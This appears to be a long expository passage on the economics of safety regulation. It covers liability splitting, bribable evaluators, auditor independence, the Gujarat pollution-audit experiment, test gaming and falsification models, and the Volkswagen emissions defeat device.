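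The principle assumes that the partner always leaves the developer enough money to pay its share. Pommey (2020) questions this assumption in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*. If the regulator cannot see the private contract, the partner gains by letting the developer go bankrupt, because neither of them then pays the part of the fine that the developer cannot cover. Pommey cites evidence that large firms deliberately leave hazardous work to small companies with few assets.

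Suppose the regulator can only fine, the fine is 800, and the cost of care is still 500*e*². The developer has 50, and the partner is rich, has all the bargaining power and earns enough from the business to stay in it. If the partner owes the whole fine, care is 0.40. If each owes half, the developer can pay only 50 of its 400, so the pair expects to lose 450, and care drops to about 0.32. If the developer owes everything, care is 0.05.

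Pommey concludes that the whole fine should fall on the partner. This also gives the developer its largest rent, even though the developer may have been careless, because a partner facing the full fine wants the developer to take care and has to pay it to do so. How the fine is split again makes no difference if the regulator can always recover from the partner whatever the developer fails to pay.

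Pommey qualifies this advice. If the full fine would drive the partner out of a business worth keeping, the regulator has to reduce what the pair expects to pay, either by cutting the fine or by moving some of it to the developer. If the developer holds most of the bargaining power and cannot receive a bonus after an accident, fining only the partner can lead to more care than is worth its cost.

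The partner may also be unable to pay. Tirole distinguishes a well-diversified guarantor, such as the insurers that later proposals would require for AI developers, from a parent company, supplier or customer that could itself fail if it had to pay. He models a group of firms that monitor one another and share liability. When some fail, charging the survivors can make sound firms fail too and cause new harm. In his model, the state should make the survivors pay part of the cost if they tend to be healthy when others fail. If the firms tend to get into trouble together, it should support the survivors instead.

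## 1986 to 2013: when the evaluator can be bribed or depends on the developer for work

An outside evaluator is worth a great deal to the principal when neither the developer nor its partners have much to lose. In the running example, adding one cuts the rent of a developer with no wealth from 180 to 4.6. The lower figure applies if the evaluator reports what it finds, but the same contract gives the developer a reason to pay for a false report. Economists call this collusion, and since the mid-1980s they have worked out what it costs to prevent.

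### Tirole's three-party model

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, added a supervisor to the usual principal and agent. The agent knows how productive it is, and the supervisor sometimes finds evidence of this. A supervisor who learns that the agent could easily produce more can show the principal the evidence or claim to have found nothing. Hiding the evidence protects the agent's rent, so the agent will pay the supervisor to do so. Tirole argues that coalitions between supervisor and agent can considerably reduce the supervisor's effort and the flow of information within an organisation.

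The supervisor in Tirole's model can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Economists call such evidence hard information, which *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (1999) describes roughly as verifiable but hideable.

### The payment that stops a bribe

In the running example, a developer with no liable wealth takes care in return for a bonus of 17.1, paid if it passes the evaluation and no harm follows. Suppose it takes care but the evaluator still finds a failure.

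1. If the evaluator reports the failure, the developer gets nothing. If the evaluator reports a pass, the developer has a 95% chance of the bonus. Hiding the failure is therefore worth 0.95 × 17.1, or about 16.2. Call this the stake, *S*.
2. The developer has no cash for a bribe, but it can promise the evaluator a share of the bonus. Models of this kind usually assume that the two can hold each other to the promise.
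3. Part of the bribe's value is lost on the way. If a dollar of bribe is worth only *k* dollars to the evaluator, the developer's best offer is worth *kS* to it.
4. The evaluator therefore reports the failure if the principal pays it a reward *R* for doing so, where

*R* ≥ *kS*.

Khalil, Lawarree and Scott (2013), in *Private Monitoring, Collusion and the Timing of Information*, mention several reasons why *k* may be below 1, including the psychological burden of breaking the law and the fear of being found out later. If half of the bribe is lost, the principal must pay the evaluator about 8.1 for a failure report. A careful developer still fails 10% of the time, so this reward costs the principal about 0.8 on average. With the developer's expected pay of 14.6 and an evaluation fee of 2, care now costs the principal 17.4, which is less than the 20 it saves.

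Allowing bribery would cost the principal much more. Suppose nothing is lost in transfer, and the developer and the evaluator split the gain from each hidden failure equally. A careless developer fails more often, so it benefits more from bribery. The gain from taking care falls from 10 to 5.4, and the developer stops taking care. To restore care, the principal would have to raise the bonus to 31.5 and pay it after every harm-free period, which would cost about 30 on average.

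The reward adds to the principal's costs only if the principal can't recover it from the evaluator's fee. The principal could pay a fee of 1.2 after a pass and 9.3 after a failure, which averages about 2 when the developer takes care. The evaluator, whose work costs 2, would lose 0.8 on nine products out of ten. A risk-neutral evaluator with enough money to cover these losses would accept this, so preventing bribery would cost nothing. In Tirole's 1986 model, the supervisor dislikes risk and wants extra pay for an uncertain income. According to *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, his 1992 model mainly assumes a risk-neutral supervisor with limited liability, who can't be made to bear such losses.

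A developer can also bribe the evaluator before the evaluation. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to an agent who pays the supervisor not to monitor. In their model, the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information.

In the running example, bribery is a serious danger if the evaluator can issue a pass without doing the test. A developer that bought a pass in advance would save the cost of care and expect 15.4 from the bonus, compared with 4.6 after honest care. It could therefore offer the evaluator a bribe worth up to 5.4, even if half were lost in transfer. The evaluator earns only 0.8 in rewards from honestly testing a careful developer. The principal therefore needs proof that the evaluator did the test, as well as a reward for reporting failures.

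### Why a weak signal stops being enough

The result that almost any correlated signal can remove the rent from private information also fails when the evaluator can be bribed. The earlier side bet was on an estimate of the cost of care that is right 60% of the time. In that bet, a developer that claims a high cost would pay a bribe of up to 100 to change a "cheap" reading to a "costly" one.

If a bribe loses no value in transfer, the principal must pay the evaluator 100 for each "cheap" reading. Honest high-cost developers get that reading 40% of the time, so the rewards cost an average of 40 per high-cost developer, while the side bet saves a rent of 20 on each low-cost developer. The principal would do better without the estimate. Because no developer lies under these terms, the principal pays every reward for a wrong reading.

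A more accurate estimate helps because the bet can be smaller and wrong readings are rarer. In every row below, the bet saves the principal an average of 10 in rent.

| Estimate is right | Stake of a bribe | Average cost of rewards, nothing lost in transfer | Average cost of rewards, half lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 67% | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

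Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, studied a similar relationship between shareholders, an auditor and a manager with private information. They found that auditors are useful only if their information is good and the manager's liability is high. Production also stays below the efficient level, even when auditing is free, everyone is risk-neutral and punishments are unlimited.

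The developer's liability limits the size of the bet. Suppose the estimate is right 80% of the time but the developer can lose only 2. The bet then saves an average of 0.75 in rent and requires 0.25 in rewards, leaving 0.5, which would not cover even a modest fee for the estimate.

However, Kofman and Lawarree point out that a larger punishment makes collusion more expensive to prevent, because a manager who faces it can offer a larger bribe. In the table, raising the stake beyond the amount that removes the rent would only increase the evaluator's reward.

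Kofman and Lawarree also distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who charge but do not collude. In the running example, occasional external checks can replace the reward for failures. Suppose an external auditor charges 2 to establish what the first evaluator found, and an evaluator caught hiding a failure loses business worth 20. If the external auditor checks 29% of passes, the evaluator would expect to lose 5.8 by hiding a failure. The developer could offer it no more than 5.8, because the developer would keep its bonus only 71% of the time. The checks cost about 0.5 on average, compared with 0.8 for the reward.

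### False failures and extortion

An evaluator that earns 8.1 more from a failure than from a pass has a reason to fail every product, if it can invent the evidence. It could also threaten to fail a developer that has passed unless the developer pays it to report the truth. To make up for the lost reward, the evaluator would need a payment worth 8.1 to it. Because half of any payment is lost in transfer, the developer would have to pay 16.2, its whole expected bonus.

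Either way, a careful developer ends up with nothing, so it has no reason to take care. The principal needs a large reward to prevent bribery but a small one to prevent false failures.

Most of the models avoid this conflict by assumption. In Khalil and colleagues' version, the monitor can alter the signal only with the agent's help, and both see the original signal. An agent would never help produce a false failing result, so extortion cannot arise. The assumption is reasonable for a laboratory measurement that someone else can repeat, but much less reasonable for an evaluator's judgement that a firm's safety culture is poor.

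A principal can try to make the assumption true by paying for a reported failure only if the evaluator hands over the test data, or by letting the developer appeal. If a reliable second opinion costs 2, a developer that knows it passed will buy one to protect an expected bonus of 16.2. An evaluator that would lose business worth 20 if the second opinion contradicted it then has no reason to invent a failure to gain 8.1.

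### A bribable monitor or the principal's own opinion

A principal that distrusts evaluators could rely on its own assessment. But the developer can trust that assessment only if the principal gives up any penalty it collects, for example by burning the money.

Khalil and colleagues compare this problem with bribery in a model where the agent privately knows its productivity and the signal is right with probability ν. If the signal arrives after the work is done, the two arrangements cost exactly the same. The principal either burns the penalty or hands it to the monitor as a reward for refusing bribes. In both cases the signal is worth using only if

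ν > 1/(2 − ξ),

where ξ is the share of low-productivity agents. When the two types are equally common, the signal must be right more than two-thirds of the time, which matches the break-even row of the table above.

The comparison changes if the signal arrives before the work begins, because the buyer can then cut the size of the job instead of burning money. Suppose a smaller order is worth 10 less to the buyer, who also pays 10 less for it. The buyer then gains nothing by lying about the signal. An honest high-cost supplier saves perhaps 8 in costs and is 2 worse off, while a low-cost supplier posing as a high-cost one saves only 4 and is 6 worse off. The cut therefore hurts the dishonest supplier more than the honest one.

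With this tool, Khalil and colleagues find that the principal's private signal is useful whenever it is more accurate than a coin toss. Smaller orders do not prevent bribery, because the monitor cares only about money. So if bribes keep their full value in transfer, a principal with early information does better to rely on its own signal than to hire a monitor who can be bribed. If bribes lose some value in transfer, the monitor is the better choice when information arrives late, but when it arrives early, the monitor is better only if those losses are large.

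### Separate monitors before and after an accident

Some safety regulators both inspect a firm before an accident and investigate it afterwards. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, ask whether one public body should have both jobs if officials may be corruptible. They conclude that giving the jobs to separate bodies makes an investigation after an accident more likely, helps to prevent the firm from capturing its regulators, and improves welfare.

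One plausible reason is that a body that took money to hide a failure would not want to investigate the accident that follows. The firm could also buy leniency before and after an accident in a single deal. An independent investigator might discover the hidden failure, which makes the first monitor's side deal riskier.

In the running example, this threat is weak by itself. A careful developer that failed has only a 5% chance of causing harm, so an evaluator that would lose business worth 20 if an investigator exposed it expects to lose only 1. The reward for reporting failures could therefore fall from 8.1 to 7.1. The investigation could replace the reward entirely only if the evaluator had about 160 to lose. Random checks on passes deter more because they do not depend on an accident.

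### Auditors who need the next contract

An evaluator that the developer hires and pays may slant its reports in the developer's favor even without a bribe. Suppose that the developer takes its business elsewhere if the evaluator reports a failure, and that its future contracts are worth a profit of 5 to the evaluator. To get an honest report, the principal must now pay the evaluator 13.1 for reporting a failure, 8.1 to match the possible bribe and 5 to make up for the lost client. The developer doesn't have to promise anything or break any law, and it can switch to another evaluator that will do the work just as well.

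Between 2009 and 2011, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when a regulator removes this dependence (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and report to the plant and the regulator.

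The scheme had safeguards on paper. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of anyone who filed false reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. Plants outside the reform paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

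The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system with four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
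4. From the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

The last part rewarded auditors for accuracy rather than for each violation they reported, so they had no reason to invent violations.

### What the auditors reported

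Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants outside the reform to find out how honest the ordinary audits were. The clearest results are for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in boiler smoke. Auditors under the old arrangement reported 93% of plants below the legal limit, with 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

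| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, as the 39% in the first row shows. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted better auditors.

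These figures also give a rough idea of how much the reform improved the signal. If auditors passed every compliant reading, those in the ordinary system also passed about 65% of the readings that broke the limit, so a compliant reading was only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as a violating one. In the reformed system they passed about 14% of violating readings, a ratio of about 7. Both ratios are upper limits, since auditors may also have reported some compliant readings as violations. At those ratios, paying a developer with no wealth to take care that costs 10 would leave it a rent of about 19 in the ordinary system and 1.6 in the reformed one.

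### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction came from water pollutants, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Part of the average effect depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues cap the top 1% of readings, the effect shrinks to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had poor records and other samples from them also gave very high readings.

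The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. The drop in emissions seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, which still exceeded the limit. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. It also had a record of acting on evidence, having cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest audits probably would have changed little if the regulator had been unable to impose penalties.

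### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, payment from a central fund, backchecks and pay for accuracy, because the reformed plants got them all together. The sample was too small to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work well individually. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could add a side payment to an auditor's fixed fee. If plants still chose their auditors, checks alone would do little, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

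Two further pieces of evidence do not come from random assignment. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to its trend, at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, if nothing else changed then. There are also tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately at plants outside the reform after a backcheck at one of those plants.

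The higher fee alone was probably not enough. Honest work under the reform brought an auditor about 21,000 rupees more per plant than the old system did, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that it also cost about 26,000 rupees more in travel, sampling and laboratory charges.

They caution that the results may not carry over to other industries or countries. The backchecks also depended on a measurement that a second team could repeat at the same outlet within days, which many safety evaluations lack. In Gujarat, auditors in both groups arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day of the visit and switch them off afterwards, and even an honest auditor would record a clean plant.

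## 1989 to 2022: when the developer can game the test

Gaming means spending effort to improve a signal without improving what the signal is supposed to reveal. Plants in Gujarat, for example, could run their pollution controls only on the day of an auditor's visit. The rents calculated so far rest on the assumption that a developer can raise its odds of passing an evaluation only by taking care or by corrupting the evaluator. If it can also game the test, an honest evaluator may be worth little.

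### How gaming changes the bonus

In the running example, a bonus of 17.1 for a pass without harm is enough to make a developer with no liable wealth take care, and it leaves the developer a rent of 4.6. Suppose the developer can instead skip care and spend an amount *k* on gaming the test, for example by tuning the product to the evaluator's checks. Suppose also that gaming raises a careless developer's chance of passing from 30% to 80%, leaves its probability of harm at 10%, and does not help a developer that has taken care. The chance of a pass without harm is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for a developer that games the test, compared with 0.855 for a careful developer and 0.27 for one that does nothing.

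If *k* is 2, the old bonus no longer works, because gaming earns the developer 0.72 × 17.1 − 2 = 10.3 on average, more than twice what it earns from care. The principal pays 12.3 on average and gets no reduction in harm.

To buy care, the principal has to make it pay at least as well as gaming:

0.855*B* − 10 ≥ 0.72*B* − *k*, so *B* ≥ (10 − *k*)/0.135.

The bonus has to be large because a developer that games the test instead of taking care saves 10 − *k* and lowers its chance of the bonus by only 13.5 percentage points. If *k* is 2, the bonus rises to 59.3 and the principal pays about 51 on average, far more than the 20 that care saves.

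| Cost of gaming | Bonus | Expected payment | Rent | Worth it to save 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 63.3 | 53.3 | No |
| 2 | 59.3 | 50.7 | 40.7 | No |
| 4 | 44.4 | 38.0 | 28.0 | No |
| 6 | 29.6 | 25.3 | 15.3 | No |
| 6.8 | 23.4 | 20 | 10 | Break-even |
| 7.7 or more | 17.1 | 14.6 | 4.6 | Yes |

Rewarding any event other than a pass without harm would not help. A pass without harm is 3.17 times as likely with care as with plain neglect and 1.19 times as likely with care as with gaming. No other combination of verdict and outcome has a higher ratio in either comparison.

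To find the cost at which gaming stops mattering, let the rewarded event have probability *a* with care, *g* with gaming and *b* with neither, and let care cost *c*.

1. Without gaming, the cheapest bonus is *c*/(*a* − *b*), as before, and care and neglect then pay the developer the same.
2. Gaming adds *g* − *b* to a careless developer's chance of the bonus, so it is worth (*g* − *b*) × *c*/(*a* − *b*).
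3. The developer has no reason to game if gaming costs at least that much:

*k* ≥ *c* × (*g* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

Gaming becomes harmless when its cost reaches a threshold, which is the cost of care times the share of the evidence gap that gaming closes. In the example, care raises the chance of a pass without harm by 58.5 points, and gaming closes 45 of them, or 77%, so the threshold is 7.7. If gaming raised the pass rate only to 50%, it would close 31% of the gap, and the threshold would be 3.1. Hafalir and Menzies, in *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model with Lying Costs*, find a similar threshold for an agent who dislikes lying, above which the principal can offer the first-best contract. But in the running example, a high cost of gaming only brings the rent back down to 4.6.

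Below the threshold, the rent equals what a gaming developer would collect:

rent = (*c* − *k*)/(*r* − 1) − *k* − *W*,

or zero if this is negative, where *r* = *a*/*g* is the evidence ratio of care to gaming and *W* is liable wealth. If gaming is free and passes products 90% of the time, as often as care does, the verdict no longer distinguishes a careful developer from a gaming one. The bonus rises to 222 and the rent returns to 180, exactly what it was without an evaluator.

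Liable wealth helps here too. If gaming costs 2, the principal will buy care once the developer can lose about 31, compared with 170 without the evaluator. An evaluation that is quite cheap to game may therefore still be useful when the developer has some money at stake.

The principal can also look for gaming directly and withhold the bonus if it catches the developer, even if the developer has no wealth to pay a fine. If gaming costs 2, an inspector who detects it 46% of the time would make the original bonus of 17.1 sufficient again. Detecting it 29% of the time would make it just worthwhile for the principal to pay for care, before counting the inspector's fee and any mistaken accusations.

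### Safety work that the evaluation does not cover

Gaming a test need not involve deception. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent who divides effort among several tasks when the principal can measure only some of them. It starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to concentrate on the basic skills in standardised exams. The paper also mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who went further and gave her students answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

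If the agent is risk-neutral and does some of both tasks, their formula for the best reward per unit of measured work is

α₁ = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the marginal values of measured and unmeasured work, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much unmeasured work one more unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 5 and displaces half an hour of other teaching worth 6 an hour. The reward should then be 5 − 3 = 2. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −1. A negative reward would not work because a teacher can always lower scores without effort. The best contract therefore ignores the scores, even if they measure basic skills perfectly.

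Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why contracts for home repairs rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can measure delay but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract that is linear in measured performance pays a fixed sum, even to a risk-neutral contractor. Any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all its effort into speed. With a fixed sum, the contractor does not mind how it divides its time, so it can follow the owner's wishes.

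This argument assumes that people do a certain amount of work without extra pay. To see why that matters for safety, suppose that of the 10 that care costs, 4 is for work that the evaluation covers and 6 is for work that it does not. The covered work alone raises the pass rate to 90% and cuts the probability of harm from 10% to 8%. Adding the uncovered work cuts the probability of harm to 5%.

A developer that does only the covered work has an 82.8% chance of passing without harm, compared with 85.5% for one that does all the work. To get the remaining work done, the principal would need to offer a bonus of 6/0.027 = 222 and would pay 190 on average, as much as it would without an evaluator. It does better to buy only the covered work, which takes a bonus of 7.2, costs 5.9 on average and reduces expected harm by 8.

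This contract is worthwhile only because the developer would not have done the work the test does not cover anyway. Suppose its engineers would have done that work out of professional pride, cutting expected harm by 12, and a bonus for passing would shift their time to the work the test covers, which cuts expected harm by 8. The principal would then be paying for a less safe product. A fixed payment would be better, as in the contract for home repairs.

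Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting activities that compete for the agent's time. Another remedy is to group tasks into jobs by how easily the principal can measure them, so that strong incentives for the measurable tasks do not draw effort away from the rest.

Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that an imperfect measure causes a loss even if the agent is risk-neutral. The loss depends on how closely the measure follows the principal's objective. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the model, the agent exerts effort in the wrong circumstances, and the best incentives are weaker than the standard theory predicts.

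Suppose extra preparation always improves a product's test score and always costs the developer 8, but it reduces expected harm by 12 half the time and has no effect on harm otherwise. The developer knows which case applies and the principal does not. If the principal pays 8 for the better score, the developer prepares in both cases, so the principal spends 8 to save 6 on average. The principal therefore pays nothing for the score and loses the net gain of 4 that preparation would bring when it reduces harm.

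### Contracts that tolerate falsification

A developer can also leave its work unchanged and alter the record. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, consider a risk-averse person with an uncertain income who shares the risk with a risk-neutral partner. Both can see the reported income, but the risk-averse person can falsify it at a cost. The best contract that never induces falsification typically fixes the payment for low incomes, then raises it by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income.

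The cost of falsifying a record limits how strongly a payment can depend on it. If hiding a dollar of income costs 30 cents, a contract that takes 40 cents of every extra dollar gives people a reason to hide income. Preventing all falsification can therefore mean giving up much of the record's purpose, and Lacker and Weinberg find that the best contract sometimes allows some falsification.

In *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1995), the principal allows falsification because it can reduce information rents. In one variant of the running example, care costs 10 for half of all developers and 30 for the other half. Suppose each developer submits accounts, and falsifying them by an amount *x* costs *x*²/100. A low-cost developer that wants to claim a cost of 30 must inflate its accounts by 20, which costs 4, so the principal has to leave it a rent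 of 20 − 4 = 16.

Now suppose the principal pays 31 to any developer that claims a high cost, but requires accounts showing a cost of 40. A high-cost developer inflates its accounts by 10, which costs 1, and breaks even. A low-cost developer would have to inflate its accounts by 30, which costs 9, so it would gain only 31 − 10 − 9 = 12. The principal pays each high-cost developer 1 more and each low-cost developer 4 less. It knows that the high-cost developers' accounts are false, but requiring them makes it more expensive for a low-cost developer to claim a high cost.

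In Lauzier's *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021), an entrepreneur chooses a hidden level of effort and, after seeing the profit, can secretly borrow money to make it look larger. If each borrowed dollar costs the same, the best contract never induces manipulation.

Suppose an investor promises the entrepreneur 150 if the profit is 200 and nothing if it is 100, and the entrepreneur can borrow at 10% interest. After a profit of 100, the entrepreneur borrows 100 to report 200, collects 150, repays 110 and keeps 40. The investor could instead pay 40 for a reported profit of 100. The entrepreneur would earn the same after every outcome, so the incentive to work would not change, and the investor would save the 10 in interest.

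This replacement can fail if larger loans cost more per dollar. Suppose it costs 55 to inflate the profit by 50 and 150 to inflate it by 100, and the promised bonus for a profit of 200 is 160. An entrepreneur with a profit of 100 or 150 would inflate it to 200, earning 10 or 105 after the cost of inflating it. If the investor paid these sums directly, an entrepreneur with a profit of 100 would inflate it by 50, collect 105 and keep 50 instead of 10. Removing the manipulation would require a flatter contract, which gives the entrepreneur less reason to work.

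Lauzier finds that the investor may then prefer to tolerate manipulation, as long as a large bonus makes the entrepreneur work harder and the manipulation is infrequent enough. He also discusses a model by Crocker and Slemrod in which small lies have little downside for the person telling them. In that model, only completely flat contracts prevent all manipulation, and they give no reason to work.

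These arguments include only the losses of the people who sign the contract. An investor who tolerates inflated profit reports bears the resulting loss, but accident victims have no say in whether the developer may falsify its safety record. A regulator acting for the victims would also have to count the extra harm to them when deciding whether to tolerate falsification.

### Setting the pass mark too high

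A test designer can also anticipate gaming. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models a regulator that must approve or reject a product after a test. Every developer wants approval and can secretly falsify what goes into the test, but larger falsifications cost more.

In one of their illustrations, products have true scores spread evenly between −3 and 2. The regulator's gain or loss from approving a product equals the product's true score, so it wants to approve those at 0 or above. Approval is worth 1 to the developer, and raising the apparent score by *d* costs it γ*d*/(1 + *d*), where γ measures how expensive falsification is.

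If γ is 2, raising the score by 1 costs 1. With a pass mark of 0, the developer of every product scoring between −1 and 0 would falsify the score to get approval. The regulator does better with a pass mark of 1. Developers of good products with scores between 0 and 1 then falsify their scores up to the mark, because this costs them no more than approval is worth. For products scoring below 0, reaching the mark would cost more than approval is worth. The regulator therefore approves every good product and rejects every bad one.

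Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test has to rely on it. Developers of good products pay for the test's accuracy, because many of them spend money falsifying results to get approval they deserved.

If falsification is cheaper, some bad products can reach even the top score. The best test then gives these products a small chance of approval without falsification. When γ is 1.3, for example, the developer of a product just below 0 could reach the top score and certain approval at a cost of 0.87. A 13% chance of approval without falsification is worth as much to the developer, so it has no reason to falsify. If falsification is cheaper still, the regulator must also reject some good products at random, because otherwise developers of very bad products would gain by falsifying.

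The table shows the best test for each of the three costs in the illustration and for the case where falsification is free. The last column compares the regulator's gain with what it would gain if it could see every true score.

| Cost of falsification, γ | Pass mark | Good products approved | Highest chance for a bad product | Regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
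| 1.3 | 2 | 100% | 13% | 98% |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 77% |
| 0 | No mark works | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When falsification is free, every product can produce any result, so the regulator learns nothing from the test. In the illustration, the regulator then rejects every product because the average one is bad. This corresponds to the case in the running example where gaming costs nothing and passes the test as often as care does, except that the principal there still has the accident record.

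Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when falsification is cheap, raising its cost benefits developers too, on average, because the regulator can then approve products more often. At intermediate costs, however, raising the cost reduces developers' average payoff.

Their method assumes that the regulator knows what falsification costs, and that one large falsification never costs more than several smaller ones that add up to it. The second assumption excludes the investor's second problem above, where inflating the profit by 100 costs 150 if done at once but 110 if done in two steps of 50.

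Perez-Richet and Skreta study tests that measure the product and also show how much the agent has falsified, so the regulator can give the same result less weight when there is more falsification. Using this information fully requires more grades than pass and fail. The information helps most when falsification costs the agent little, and if falsification costs nothing, the regulator can learn nothing from the test without it.

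### When a gameable test does harm

Before the evaluator's fee, a test that a developer can game never makes the principal worse off if the principal can decide in advance to ignore the result. In the running example, the principal could pay the same bonus after a pass and after a fail. The developer would then have no reason to game, and care would cost the principal the same as without an evaluator. The principal would gain from any better use of the result. The same reasoning applies to Perez-Richet and Skreta's regulator, which could always choose a test that gives every product the same result.

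The argument fails if a law or an earlier contract already fixes the reward for passing. If the principal has promised 17.1 for a pass without harm and then discovers that gaming the test costs the developer 2, it must still pay 12.3 on average. With no evaluation and no contract, it would have paid nothing and faced the same risk of harm.

It also fails if the principal cannot commit to ignoring the result. Suppose half of all products are safe, developers do not know which, and buyers will pay 20 more for a safe product than for an unsafe one. Without a test, buyers pay 10 more than the price of an unsafe product for every product. A test passes 90% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones, and gaming raises the pass rate for unsafe products to 80%. Buyers who expect gaming pay 10.6 extra for a product that passes and 6.7 extra for one that fails.

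Gaming raises a developer's chance of passing from 60% to 85%, which earns it about 1 more on average. If gaming costs 0.5, every developer does it. The average premium is still 10, so each developer spends 0.5 without any overall gain. Developers would be better off if buyers could promise to pay 10 whatever the result, but no buyer wants to pay that much after seeing a fail.

Finally, other people may rely on a pass even if the principal does not. In slides on their work, Perez-Richet and Skreta note that the decisions that follow a test are often made by several third parties who do not coordinate and whom a contract cannot bind. Their examples include investors who rely on credit ratings and consumers who rely on drug approvals.

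Suppose the principal in the running example pays no bonus, but customers pay an extra 5 for a product that has passed. Gaming raises the chance of a pass by 50 percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to the developer and costs 2. Care raises it by 60 percentage points, which is worth 3 and costs 10. The developer therefore games the test. The principal loses nothing on its contract, but customers who take the pass as proof of care believe that expected harm is 20 when it is 40.

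### Volkswagen's diesel software

Perez-Richet and Skreta illustrate their model with car emissions tests, which manufacturers have manipulated with hidden software. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The law calls such software a defeat device and prohibits it.

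The notice covered model years 2009 to 2015. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* (2015), Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 of the cars in the United States since 2008. DW's *Volkswagen accused of evading clean air standards* (2015) reported that the company could face penalties of up to $18 billion if the allegations were true, which is about $37,000 per car.

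A penalty of that size may not deter gaming, because its effect depends on the chance of discovery. Perez-Richet and Skreta count expected fines as part of the cost of falsification. If a carmaker thought it had a one in a hundred chance of exposure, a penalty of $37,000 per car would add only $370 to the expected cost of cheating on each one. The cars had been on sale for about seven years before the notice.

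The EPA could not just give a pass less weight. According to the California Air Resources Board notice *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, every vehicle sold in the United States must have an EPA certificate of conformity. The rules therefore fixed the reward for passing, the right to sell the car, in advance. Buyers also relied on the certificate, and most of them had no practical way to measure what their cars emitted on the road.

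Carmakers do most emissions testing at their own facilities, and the EPA audits the data and tests some vehicles itself. An honest evaluator would not have solved the problem, because the software responded to the test conditions, whoever ran the test. A car that broke the standard on the road could pass as reliably as one that met it, so a pass had an evidence ratio close to 1.

A stricter limit probably would not have helped much either. Perez-Richet and Skreta's high pass mark works because large falsifications cost more than small ones. Volkswagen's software could get a car past any limit that the full emissions controls could meet, and it could hide emissions of twice the limit or 40 times the limit. The only extra cost of hiding more might have been a higher expected fine.

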